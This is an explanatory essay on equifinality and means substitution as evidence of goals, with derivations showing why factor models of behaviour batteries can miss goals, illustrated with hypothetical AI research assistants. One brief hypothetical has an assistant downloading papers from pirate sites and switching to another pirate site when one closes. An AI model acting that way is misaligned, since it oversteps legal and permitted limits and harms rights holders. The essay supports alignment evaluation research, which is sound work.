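# Equifinality and means substitution: evidence of goals that correlations can miss

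## What are goals, habits, interchangeable means and factor models?

Equifinality is the property that different means lead to the same end. An agent with a goal can therefore switch to another means when its usual one is blocked. Biologists and psychologists have long treated such switching as a mark of goal-directed behaviour. Researchers who want to know what drives a person, an animal or an AI system often record many behaviours, look at which ones rise and fall together, and infer a common cause. Switching complicates this method because behaviours that substitute for one another may not rise and fall together.

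Suppose an AI research assistant fetches scientific papers from three databases, A, B and C. Every morning its user sends a list of twenty titles, and the assistant collects ten papers from A, six from B and four from C. Nearly all the papers are in all three databases, and A is the fastest, up to an hourly limit. There are two versions of this assistant, with identical logs. The goal assistant tries to get the papers into the user's folder, and it picks its queries because they lead to that result. The habit assistant has three separate routines. When a list arrives, one sends the first ten titles to A, another sends the next six to B, and the third sends the remaining four to C. No part of the habit assistant checks whether the papers arrive.

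Then A goes down. The habit assistant still sends ten titles to A and gets ten error messages. It collects its usual six papers from B and four from C, so the user ends up with ten. The goal assistant notices that ten titles are missing and requests them from B and C. B might now supply twelve papers and C eight, giving the user all twenty.

### Goals and habits

A goal is an end state that organises an agent's behaviour, so that the agent selects actions because they lead to it. Psychologists often use the word to mean more than this. *GOALIATH*, a theory paper on goal-directed behaviour, cites Austin and Vancouver's definition of goals as "internal representations of desired states" and also gives two criteria from Heyes and Dickinson. The belief criterion requires evidence that the agent knows how its action relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it in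 some sense wants the outcome. For the research assistant, we can check whether it has the information that B holds the missing papers, and whether it stops fetching once the user no longer needs papers. Experimenters use the term devaluation for a change like this last one, which makes the end less worth having but leaves the means available.

A habit is a tendency to take a particular action in a particular situation, regardless of what the action now leads to. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) opens with a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, although he knows builders have closed it, and then turns toward one that is still open. In the paper's account, the familiar surroundings directly triggered his walk to the closed door, and a goal took over only when he met the barrier. An agent can therefore have both habits and goals, and can switch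 from one to the other within a minute.

People usually form habits by repeating a rewarded action in a stable setting, and the action may keep serving a purpose that no longer drives it. Wood and colleagues give the example of fastening a seatbelt, which keeps a person safe whether or not a conscious or unconscious thought of safety precedes it. Similarly, the habit assistant delivers papers every ordinary morning because a programmer wanted papers and wrote routines that deliver them, so good results alone do not show that the assistant itself has that goal.

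Kruglanski and Szumowska, the source of the professor story, don't accept this distinction. They hold that goals drive all human action, including habits, and explain the professor's behaviour by a leftover goal of using the old entrance, which was stronger than the goal of using the new one. Wood and colleagues object that this view can't be refuted, because a theorist can always propose another goal after the fact. One could likewise say that the habit assistant has three small goals, to have queried A, to have queried B and to have queried C, and its behaviour during the outage would then look purposeful. Naming the goal before running the test avoids this problem. An outage can help show whether the assistant has the goal of getting the papers, but probably not whether it has any goal at all.

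The opposite mistake is to treat every failure to adapt as a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a badly executed devaluation makes goal-directed actions look like habits, because it makes sense to keep working for an outcome that has kept its value. An assistant that does nothing about the outage might likewise have the goal but not know that B holds the same papers. Calling an action a habit therefore requires positive evidence that the situation triggers it. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, looked for such evidence in rats. Two signals each cued a different response, and both responses earned the same outcome. The rats' responding did not change when the outcome lost its value, and each response stayed tied to its own signal. A rat can thus have two habits that lead to the same outcome, just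 as the habit assistant has three routines that do.

### Means, substitution and blocking

A means is an action or route that can bring about a given end. *Variety among Means* (Etkin, 2023), a consumer psychology paper, counts products and services as means along with behaviours, and calls all the means to one goal that goal's equifinality set. Queries to A, B and C form such a set when the end is getting the papers.

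The three databases are equifinal for both assistants, because they hold the same papers whoever is asking. Means substitution is an agent's use of another means to the same end when the usual one is unavailable or has become costly. If A began to charge ten dollars a paper and the assistant sent its requests to B instead, that would also be substitution. Only the goal assistant substitutes, although both assistants have the same alternatives.

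An outage happens by accident, whereas blocking is a deliberate experimental change that makes one means unavailable but leaves the end attainable by others. A researcher might cut off A to see what happens. The end has to stay attainable because, if A had been the only database with those ten papers, both assistants would have delivered ten and the researcher would have learned nothing from the test.

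### Where the word "equifinality" comes from

The word "equifinality" began in embryology. The polyp *Tubularia* can regrow a lost head, which first appears as two rings of tentacle buds inside the stem. The German biologist Hans Driesch cut away one of the rings during regrowth. He reports in *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (1908) that some polyps completed what was left of the head, pushed it out of the stem and then grew the missing part. Others dissolved the remaining ring and started again, and still others made two rings out of the one. He summed this up as "one starting-point, one end, but three different means and ways". He supposed that some difference between the polyps, perhaps in age or metabolism, determined which way each took. Feeding was known to have this kind of effect in the flatworm *Planaria*, where small pieces regrew their missing parts if fed and rearranged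 their existing tissue if starved.

Sixty years later the starting points had moved to the front. For Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, equifinality means that a system can reach the same final state from different initial conditions and in different ways. His standard case is the sea urchin, which develops normally from a whole egg, from half of a divided egg or from two eggs fused together. He reports that this phenomenon led Driesch to vitalism, the doctrine that natural science cannot explain life. (Driesch was warier than that about the polyps, and declined to treat their equifinality as a proof by itself.) Von Bertalanffy's reply to vitalism was that any open system, one that exchanges matter with its surroundings, behaves this way if it settles into a steady state. Let a substance flow into a vessel at a constant rate *E* and break down at a rate of *k* times its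 concentration *Q*:

dQ/dt = E − kQ

*Q* rises when it is below *E*/*k* and falls when it is above, so it ends at *E*/*k* wherever it began. The vessel is equifinal in von Bertalanffy's sense, but nobody would say it has a goal, and he himself puts "goal" in quotation marks when he defines the property. Equifinality also doesn't distinguish living things from machines, although he had argued that it did. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, a dictionary entry, notes that computer models of such behaviour have blurred that distinction.

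The two senses often appear together. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Equifinality* gives both in consecutive sentences. *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (Russell, 2018), a reprinted chapter of a 1945 book by the marine biologist E. S. Russell, also combines different ways and different beginnings in a single rule. Russell gives a separate rule that when one of several methods fails, the animal makes more use of the others. A dung beetle that has lost its hind legs rolls its ball with its middle legs and the stumps, but one that has lost only its front legs is helpless because no other limb can do their thrusting.

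Psychologists kept the idea that one end can be reached by many means, but mostly dropped the idea that it can be reached from many starting points. In the account of goals that Wood and colleagues take from Kruglanski and others, a hungry person seeking comfort might choose pizza, fried chicken or pie, and any of them would do. This is the sense that applies to the research assistant, where several databases can serve the same goal.

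### Correlations and the one-factor model

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how two quantities vary together over a set of cases. Suppose a company runs two hundred research assistants, and a researcher counts how many queries each one sends to A, B and C in a month. The counts for A and B correlate positively if assistants that query A more than average also tend to query B more than average, and negatively if they tend to query B less than average. If neither pattern holds, the correlation is near zero.

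To calculate the correlation between two counts, the researcher first standardises each count by subtracting its average over all assistants and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average. The correlation is the average, over all assistants, of the product of the two standardised counts. An assistant that is 1 standard deviation above average on A and 1.5 above on B contributes +1.5 to that average, and one that is 1 above on A and 1 below on B contributes −1. The cases could also be two hundred days for a single assistant, and the correlation might then be quite different.

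A factor model explains a set of correlations by a few unobserved variables called factors. The simplest version has one factor, *F*, and says that each standardised behaviour is its loading times the factor plus a remainder of its own:

x<sub>A</sub> = λ<sub>A</sub>F + e<sub>A</sub>  
x<sub>B</sub> = λ<sub>B</sub>F + e<sub>B</sub>  
x<sub>C</sub> = λ<sub>C</sub>F + e<sub>C</sub>

The loading λ gives the strength and sign of the relation between one behaviour and the factor. A behaviour with a loading of 0.9 follows the factor closely, one with a loading of 0 is unrelated to it, and one with a negative loading falls as the factor rises. The remainders *e* are independent of the factor and of one another. The factor *F* and the behaviours each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

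The model's prediction about correlations follows in one step. Multiply x<sub>A</sub> by x<sub>B</sub> and average over all the assistants. Every product that contains a remainder averages to zero, because the remainders are independent of everything else. What is left is λ<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>B</sub> times the average of *F*², which is 1. So the correlation of two behaviours is the product of their loadings. With invented loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the numbers are these:

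| Queries to | Loading | Share of variance due to the factor | Correlation with A | Correlation with B | Correlation with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1 |

In practice, researchers observe the correlations and calculate the loadings from them. Here 0.72 × 0.45 ÷ 0.40 gives 0.81, the square of A's loading, so the loading is 0.9 (or −0.9 if one reverses the sign of the factor and all its loadings).

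The independence of the remainders is a strong assumption. It is usually called local independence, and it means that the behaviours are independent of one another once the factor is held constant (Bollen 2002, *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*). Among assistants with the same value of *F*, those that query A unusually often should query B no more or less often than the rest. Bollen notes that the observed behaviours must then have no direct or indirect effects on each other, which is hard to reconcile with an assistant that queries B because its queries to A failed.

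The arithmetic also doesn't establish what a factor is. Bollen collects definitions of a factor as a real property of people, a hypothetical construct in the researcher's mind, or just a compact summary of many variables. The researcher names a factor by looking at which behaviours load on it and choosing a word.

### Why AI researchers want to infer goals from test batteries

People who test AI systems want to learn, from a manageable number of tests, something that still holds in untested situations. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that scores on particular tasks are not enough for this, and that evaluators need the variables behind the scores. Factor analysis is one way to identify them. These variables include propensities as well as abilities, since a system that can assign staff to tasks well may still do it badly if a propensity distorts its decisions. The paper measures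 four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar abilities but different propensities differed predictably in task performance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides rubrics and test items for more work of this kind, and cites the European Union's AI Code of Practice as one reason to do it.

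Goals are a more ambitious target. According to *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), inferring an agent's goals and values from its actions is a leading proposal for verifying that a deployed AI system is aligned, meaning roughly that it pursues what people intend. The paper also notes that this is difficult because one observable action can stem from several internal states. *Position* (2026) argues for behavioural testing of AI agents, in which evaluators use sequences of actions to work out which objectives, constraints or heuristics drive an agent. Which of these they find matters a good deal for predicting what the agent will do when circumstances change. If an assistant downloads papers from a pirate site out of habit, closing the site stops the downloads, but if its goal is to get the papers, it may turn to another pirate site.

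Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, have already applied factor analysis to 24 models' scores on alignment tests. Factors are not always what their names suggest. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a factor called "Responsible", on which a model scores high if it writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks". Another, "Talkative", reflects a model's use of full sentences and is unrelated to how much it writes. Either factor could reflect a habit of style rather than a goal.

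A battery that neither blocks a means nor changes the value of the end produces passive data, like the assistants' logs from mornings when all three databases are up. Factor models of such data raise two questions. Can an agent work steadily toward a goal without any factor corresponding to it? And when a factor does appear, can it be a habit, or a bundle of habits, mislabeled as a goal?

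## Why would switching to another means be evidence of a goal?

An outage at one database was enough to tell apart two research assistants with identical logs. The reasoning behind that test has four steps:

1. An agent with a goal selects actions because they lead to a particular end.
2. If one action stops leading to that end while another still does, such an agent should tend to take up the other.
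3. A habit is tied to a situation, so an agent with only the habit should carry on as before and fail.
4. An agent is therefore more likely to switch if it has the goal than if it has only habits, and switching is evidence of the goal.

How strong this evidence is depends on two probabilities. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an assistant with the goal would switch in 90% of outages and an assistant with only habits would switch in 10%. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, a researcher who sees a switch should calculate:

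odds of a goal afterwards = odds before × P(switch | goal) ÷ P(switch | habits only)

The ratio here is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so even odds become nine to one. If the assistant doesn't switch, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9 and even odds become one to nine. Most objections to the argument amount to a claim that one of the two probabilities is wrong.

### A fixed end and varying means

The best-known version of the argument is in William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter on the history of the subject, quotes it at length. James began with things that only look purposeful. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they stick to the card and stay there. Air bubbles rise through a pail of water, but under an upturned jar full of water, they stay trapped at the top of the jar. Romeo moves straight toward Juliet, like the filings,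 but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds a way round. A frog under the jar swims back down until it finds the rim, then comes up outside. James called this "the fixed end, the varying means".

With no wall in the way, Romeo's path to Juliet looks just like an iron filing's path to a magnet, so we would learn nothing about what moves him by watching him cross an open courtyard. James took the choice of means as the mark of a mind, which is a bigger conclusion than the argument supports. A homing torpedo also corrects its course toward a ship, and few people would say it has a mind.

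In an early experiment of this kind, D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, trained rats to swim through a maze for food, then added a raised floor so that they had to wade. Wading takes different movements, but after a single run the rats did as well as they had when swimming, so they can't have learned only a fixed sequence of muscle movements. They may, however, have learned a habit of turning left at a certain junction, which a rat can follow whether it swims or wades. Whether an agent has changed its means depends on how finely we describe the means, and to infer a goal from the change, we need a description under which the old habit would have failed.

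Fritz Heider brought the idea into social psychology with *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). He wanted to explain how ordinary people judge whether someone meant to do something, a judgment they can get wrong. He made equifinality the mark of "personal causality", his term for cases where a person intends the result. Stones falling down a mountain don't change course to hit a hiker who has taken shelter, but an enemy who wants to hit the hiker with a stone will walk round the shelter.

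The philosophers of science Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel wanted a criterion for goal-directedness that would cover falcons, kidneys and missiles without mentioning minds. Braithwaite proposed plasticity in 1953, and Nagel combined it with persistence. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. The system is persistent if, within some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on its way to the outcome. A falcon is plastic because it can reach its prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it adjusts its flight when the prey moves. According to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), Nagel's own example was the human body keeping the water content of its blood at about 90%.

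Because the definition of plasticity contains an "or", a system can qualify just by arriving from many starting points, without ever using a second means. Blocking tests whether the system can use a second means, and it is also an unusual disturbance. A gust of wind pushes the falcon off its route but leaves the route open, whereas a net across the route forces the falcon to find another.

### Lee and McShea's measures

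Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned persistence and plasticity into numbers. Their measure of persistence is the share of moves that go toward the goal, corrected for chance:

P = (G/N − R) ÷ (1 − R)

*G* is the number of moves toward the goal, *N* is the total number of moves, and *R* is the probability that a randomly moving agent would move toward the goal. Random movement gives an expected score of 0, and an agent that always moves closer scores 1. If six moves in ten go toward the goal and half of all possible moves would do so, persistence is (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. At the edge of a grid, where only one possible move in three leads closer, six in ten gives a persistence of about 0.4.

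For plasticity, they plot the length of the path against the starting distance from the goal, fit a straight line, and divide 1 by its slope:

Q = 1 ÷ S

An agent that always goes straight to the goal travels one extra unit for each extra unit of starting distance, so its slope and plasticity are both 1. Wandering makes the slope steeper and lowers the plasticity.

In one demonstration, a man searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. He put one finger at the centre of a 17-by-9 grid and moved it along the grid lines, guided by touch, until he reached the source. He did this forty times, with the source in different places. On average he first felt the heat about four grid units away, or roughly 10 centimetres. His persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 over most distances and was higher where he could feel the heat. It was above zero even where he couldn't, probably in part because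 he turned back from the edges toward ground he hadn't covered. Each extra grid unit of starting distance added 5.67 steps to a typical search, and his plasticity was 0.176.

Lee and McShea also measured *E. coli* bacteria swimming toward a chemical attractant. Persistence was mostly around 0.04, so about 52 moves in 100 went the right way, compared with 50 expected by chance. Plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where they drew the finishing line. They warn against ranking the man and the bacteria because the two set-ups were so different. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components.

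I would add a limit, which matters for any use of these numbers here: neither of them records a change of means.

Lee and McShea use "plasticity" to mean directness, so an agent with a single fixed method could score a perfect 1. An experimenter also has to know where the goal is before calculating anything. They accept that no score can establish whether a system is goal-directed.

### How goal systems theory links means to a goal

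*A theory of goal-systems* (2002), by Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues, offers a cognitive account of motivation that explains how an agent comes to have a second means ready. It treats goals as structures in memory, linked to other goals and to the means of attaining them. Dugas (2014), in *Diluting Identity*, a master's thesis supervised by Kruglanski, gives the example of a student who wants to get fit and thinks of two ways to do it, joining a running group and lifting weights.

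Two means can substitute for one another when a person links both to the same goal. Shah and Kruglanski (1999), in *Aspects of goal-networks*, had already asked how people replace an ineffective behaviour with another linked to the same goal. If the student's running group disbands, lifting weights can replace it as a means to fitness. But the group may also have provided company, which lifting weights doesn't replace. The student may then switch only partly, or look for another running group, because the lost means served more than one goal.

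The theory also predicts dilution, meaning that the more means a goal has, the weaker its link to each of them. In the simplest version, the total strength of the links is fixed, so a sole means has a strength of 1, each of two equal means has 1/2, and each of four has 1/4. *The "more is less" effect in equifinal structures* (Bélanger, Schori Eyal and colleagues, 2015) found evidence for this in six studies. People thought a means was less effective after being presented with others, and strengthening the link between the goal and one means weakened the links to the others. *How many roads lead to Rome?* (Kruglanski, Pierro and Sheveland, 2011) found across four studies that people with more means to a goal were less committed to each means but more committed to the goal, as one would expect of people who are ready to switch.

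Dugas tested dilution on people's identification with groups, treating a group as a means to a sense of identity. In the first study, 199 Americans read about either one group or two groups that served the same goal, and those who read about two identified less with the target group. Reading about any second group might have had this effect, so to control for this, Dugas had all 121 participants in another study read about two groups. For 63 of them, both groups (their nationality and their gender) served the goal of identity. The other 58 read about one of these and a group that served a different goal, affiliation. Everyone then rated their identification with the target group on a 14-item scale from 1 to 7.

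| Measure | Two means to the same goal | One means to the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification with the group | 4.67 | 5.03 | p = 0.04 |
| Overlap between self and group | 4.19 | 4.43 | no significant difference |
| Perceived effectiveness of the group as a means | 4.83 | 4.76 | no significant difference |

Identification fell by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, as the theory predicts. However, in the theory this happens because people come to see the means as less effective, and there was no sign of that. Dugas suspects that participants found it odd to rate a nationality for effectiveness. The result is modest support for weaker ties, but it isn't evidence of switching, because nobody in the study lost a means.

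Having an alternative can also change behaviour before the first means fails. *Do Resit Exams Promote Lower Investments of Study Time?* describes an experiment in which people could earn a free snack by unscrambling sentences. Those who had first thought of another way to get free food were less likely to succeed. So when a researcher blocks one means, the agent may already have been putting less than full effort into it.

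### Switching without a goal

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if someone nudges it, it rolls back. It seems to be both plastic and persistent, but it has no goal. If the bowl were full of syrup, the marble would creep straight down without overshooting. It would then get a perfect 1 on both of Lee and McShea's measures, scoring higher than the man with his finger on the plate.

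Nagel excluded the marble with two conditions. The first is that a goal-directed system must have several parts that respond to one another, as when a torpedo's mechanism turns the rudder in response to a shift in the sound of a ship. The second, called orthogonality, is roughly that the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently, though Okasha finds this condition somewhat obscure. The marble fails it because its position in the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back.

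A simpler reply is to block the marble's path. If a ridge lies across the path, with a gap on the far side of the bowl, the marble comes to rest against the ridge, like the filings against James's card, and never climbs back up to go through the gap. It shows von Bertalanffy's kind of equifinality, because it reaches one end from many starting points, but it has no second means of getting there. The marble is therefore a serious objection to inferring a goal from a constant end state in passive data, but a much weaker objection to the evidence from a blocking experiment.

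Some physical systems without goals also reroute, which weakens switching as evidence of a goal. If one of a river's two channels is dammed, nearly all the water goes down the other, though the river has no goal of reaching the sea. Gravity pulls the water downhill at every point, and nothing selects a channel because of where it leads. James's frog is better evidence of a goal because it has to swim down, away from the air, before it can come up. A pull toward the surface would explain the bubbles but not the frog. A detour that first leads away from the apparent goal is therefore better evidence than a switch to the next open channel.

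Practised fallbacks are a bigger problem. A programmer could add one line telling the habit assistant to send the title to B when A returns an error. This would be a fourth habit, triggered by the error message, and the assistant would obtain the ten missing papers without checking whether any of them arrived. Suppose a researcher thinks that 60% of assistants without the goal would switch because of a line like this. The ratio then drops from 9 to 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so a switch moves even odds only to three to two in favour of the goal.

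A fallback habit and a goal lead to different behaviour once the fallback stops working. If B doesn't hold the missing papers, the goal assistant tries C, while the habit assistant stops. If A returns blank files instead of errors, nothing triggers the habit assistant's fallback. Switching to a means that the agent has never before used after a failure is therefore much stronger evidence of a goal than switching to its usual backup, and experimenters can control for this kind of practice. They can also devalue the end, since a fallback habit should continue even when nobody wants the papers any more.

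Even if an agent has a goal, it may not be the one the researcher has in mind. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole. The cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go for a bowl of cream, so its readiness to pursue something doesn't reveal what it was crouching for. Similarly, an assistant that switches from database A to database B may be trying to get the papers, fill a folder, or win the user's approval, since both databases lead to all three. A switch is evidence that the agent is pursuing a result that both means can produce. To find out which result, the researcher needs alternatives that produce one but not the others.

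Okasha discusses a biological example of the same difficulty. Some freshwater plankton change their depth over the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light level constant, although the behaviour evolved for some other benefit, which Okasha thinks is probably escape from predators. In nature, light level and safety are correlated, but an experimenter with a lamp can change the light without changing the danger from predators.

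### Having a goal without switching

The opposite error is to conclude that an agent has no goal because it didn't switch. Philosophers met this problem when trying to define a goal by what a system would do in other circumstances. Tugby changes the cat's story so that the owner offers it salmon just as the mouse appears, and the cat forgets the mouse. The cat's goal was to catch a mouse, yet it isn't true that it would have caught one if one had appeared. Lowell Nissen imagined a person who really wants to unlock a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock.

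Tugby doubts that anyone can repair such a definition without making it circular or trivial. But even if one of these cases is enough to refute the definition, switching is still evidence of a goal as long as it is more likely with the goal than without it. Okasha similarly argues against Nagel that how we can tell whether a process is goal-directed is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed.

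In practice, an agent with a goal may fail to switch for at least four reasons:

- It may lack the skill, or the limbs, like Russell's dung beetle without its front legs.
- It may not know that the alternative exists or that it leads to the same end.
- The alternative may cost too much. If B charges ten dollars a paper, an assistant with a small budget may sensibly deliver ten papers and stop.
- Another goal may forbid it. An assistant that also aims to obey copyright law won't turn to a pirate site, however many papers are there.

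*The quest for multifinality in goal pursuit* reports an experiment on the last of these. After a subtle reminder of other goals, people were willing to have lunch only in ways that would also save time. But conflict between goals doesn't always count against a means. According to *Counterfinality*, people see a means as more effective for one goal when it harms another, as when chocolate seems especially delicious to someone on a diet.

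For these reasons, an agent with the goal is less likely to switch. Suppose each of the four conditions (skill, knowledge, acceptable cost and no conflicting goal) holds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If the agent switches nine times in ten when they all hold, and never otherwise, it switches in only 37% of cases. If habits still produce a switch 10% of the time without the goal, a switch multiplies the odds of a goal by 3.7. A failure to switch multiplies them by 0.63 ÷ 0.9 = 0.7, so it is very weak evidence against a goal. Unlike fallback habits, which mainly weaken the evidence from a switch, these obstacles mainly weaken the evidence from a failure to switch.

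Someone defending the claim that the assistant has the goal could use this list to explain away any failure. Wood and colleagues made the same complaint about goals that theorists propose after the fact. Researchers can avoid this problem by treating each reason as a prediction and testing it. If an assistant does nothing when A goes down, the researcher can tell it that B holds the same papers and block A again. An assistant that had the goal but lacked the information should now send the ten missing titles to B. If it still sends them to A, missing information is no longer a good explanation, and the researcher can check its skills, budget and other goals next.

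## How can one goal make behaviours correlate negatively or not at all?

A researcher who never blocks a database has only passive data, such as how many times each of two hundred assistants queried A, B and C in a month. These counts correlate positively only if the assistants differ a lot in how much they fetch, with those that try hardest to get papers querying all three databases the most. If they all fetch about the same amount, every query to A is one that doesn't go to B, and the counts correlate negatively.

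### Sharing out the attempts

Suppose an assistant makes *T* attempts to get a paper, each using one of *k* databases. Each attempt uses database *i* with probability p<sub>i</sub>, regardless of earlier attempts, and these probabilities are the same for all assistants. *T* can vary between assistants, with mean *M* and variance *V*. N<sub>i</sub> is the number of attempts an assistant makes on database *i*.

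Fernique, Peyhardi and Durand (2018) study models of this kind in *Splitting models for multivariate count data*. These models treat how much an agent does in total separately from how it divides that total among behaviours, as does the derivation below. The derivation uses the covariance, which is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, or a correlation before standardising.

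1. Take a single attempt, and score 1 for the database it goes to and 0 for the others. It can't go to both *i* and *j*, so the product of their scores is always 0. The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, which is 0 − p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>.
2. Take only the assistants that make exactly *T* attempts. The attempts are independent, so their covariances add up to −Tp<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>.
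3. Average this over assistants with different values of *T*. The result is −Mp<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>.
4. Assistants with a higher *T* also tend to make more attempts on both databases, on average Tp<sub>i</sub> and Tp<sub>j</sub>. The covariance of these two averages is p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>V.
5. The full covariance is the sum of the results of steps 3 and 4:

Cov(N<sub>i</sub>, N<sub>j</sub>) = p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>(V − M)

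This is a special case of a formula in *Tree Pólya Splitting distributions for multivariate count data* (Valiquette, Peyhardi and colleagues, 2024). The sign depends only on whether the variance of *T* is larger or smaller than its mean.

To get the correlation, we also need the variance of each count, which has two parts for the same reason: Mp<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>) from the random choice of database and p<sub>i</sub>²V from the differences in *T*. If all *k* databases are equally likely, dividing the covariance by this variance gives:

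correlation = (V − M) ÷ (M(k − 1) + V)

With three databases and an average of twelve attempts, the results are:

| Variance of *T* | Standard deviation of *T* | Calculation | Correlation between any two databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −12 ÷ 24 | −0.5 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 0 ÷ 36 | 0 |
| 48 | 6.9 | 36 ÷ 72 | +0.5 |

In all three rows, the assistants have the same goal and divide their attempts in the same way. The rows differ only in how much the total number of attempts varies between assistants. A goal therefore produces negative correlations when agents pursue it about equally, and positive ones when some pursue it much more than others.

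If attempts came at random times and at the same average rate for every assistant, *T* would follow a Poisson distribution. Its variance would equal its mean, which is the break-even point. If the assistants' rates also differed, the variance would exceed the mean and the correlation would be positive. The correlation can therefore be negative only if something keeps the total steadier than chance would. A goal that an agent can complete will often do this. For example, if every user wants twelve papers and every assistant stops at twelve, *V* is close to 0. An assistant that tries to collect as many papers as possible has no such stopping point.

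Valiquette and colleagues cite a proof that in the Poisson case the counts are fully independent, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. An assistant's count for A therefore carries no information about its count for B, so a more sophisticated statistic than the correlation wouldn't help the researcher.

Negative correlations also weaken as the number of means grows. When *V* is 0, the correlation is −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two databases, −0.5 for three and only −0.1 for eleven. In a sample of two hundred assistants, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.07 in either direction between unrelated counts, so a researcher could easily overlook −0.1.

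### Agents that prefer different means

Real agents probably won't all divide their attempts in the same way. One assistant might send nearly everything to A and another nearly everything to B. Valiquette and colleagues' general formula covers this case by letting each agent draw its own set of probabilities. A parameter, which I'll call *s*, measures how alike the agents' preferences are. A large *s* means that they all divide their attempts in about the same way, and a small *s* means that most of them have a strong favourite. The correlation is positive only if:

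s > M² ÷ (V − M)

For the last row of the table above, with a mean of 12 and a variance of 48, this threshold is 144 ÷ 36 = 4. The formula gives these correlations when each database gets a third of the attempts overall:

| *s* | Standard deviation of the share that an assistant gives to A | Correlation between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| No differences in preference | 0 | +0.50 |
| 12 | 0.13 | +0.22 |
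| 4 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.21 |

So the correlation can be zero even when the assistants differ greatly in how much they fetch, if they also differ enough in which database they prefer.

In each of these examples, the correlations between databases all have the same sign. Valiquette and colleagues get mixed signs by splitting the total in stages, and they try this on counts of caddisflies. Suppose every assistant makes twelve attempts, and can query databases A and B or write to librarians C and D. Half of the assistants make ten database queries and write to librarians twice, and the other half do the reverse. Each query is equally likely to go to A or B, and each message to C or D. The counts for A and B then correlate at +0.45, and the counts for A and C at −0.73. Someone looking for common causes could easily conclude that the assistants have two opposed goals, using databases and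 talking to people, although all of them are trying to get papers.

### One action per agent

Some tests let each agent act only once. An evaluator might ask for a single paper and record which database the assistant used, if any. No assistant can then score 1 for both database A and database B, so the average product of the two scores is 0. The covariance is minus the share of assistants that used A times the share that used B. It is never positive, however much the assistants differ in eagerness or preferences.

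If a share *q* of the assistants act and each of those picks one of *k* databases with equal probability, the correlation between the use of any two databases is −q ÷ (k − q). With three databases, it is −0.5 if all the assistants act, −0.2 if half of them do and about −0.03 if a tenth do.

An assistant that picked a database by rolling a die would produce the same negative correlation, because it follows from the design of the test. So although substitution between means can make correlations negative, a negative correlation isn't evidence of substitution. Adding up each assistant's choices over many requests avoids this built-in correlation, because the totals can rise together if some assistants act on more requests than others.

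### When one means is only a backup

So far the assistants have used all their databases all the time. Suppose instead that each assistant uses B only when A is down. In a battery where A always works, every assistant scores 0 on B. A score that never varies has no correlation with anything, so a researcher might drop B as irrelevant, even though the battery contains no information about how B relates to the goal.

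Now let the researcher run two trials with each assistant, one with A open and one with A blocked. Half of the assistants have the goal of getting the paper, and they get it from A if A is open and from B if it isn't, in 90% of trials. The other half lack the goal and do the same in only 10% of trials. No assistant can get a paper from A while A is blocked. With these invented numbers, the correlation between A and B depends on which trials the researcher compares:

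| Trials compared | P(uses A) | P(uses B) | P(uses both) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open trials only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Blocked trials only | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |
| All trials pooled | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Each assistant's use of A when open, paired with its use of B when A is blocked | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | +0.64 |

In the pooled trials, A and B look like rivals because an assistant uses one exactly when it can't use the other. The last row compares each assistant with itself across the two conditions. Assistants that use A when they can are mostly the ones that use B when they must, so the correlation is strongly positive. (A practised fallback habit could produce the same pattern, so the positive correlation doesn't settle whether the assistants have a goal.)

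The pooled correlation also depends on how often A is blocked. It is −0.33 when A is down in half of all trials, as in the table, −0.21 when A is down in a tenth of trials, and −0.07 when A is down in one trial in a hundred. The assistants are the same in each case, so a researcher with passive data could mistake a change in A's reliability for a change in the assistants.

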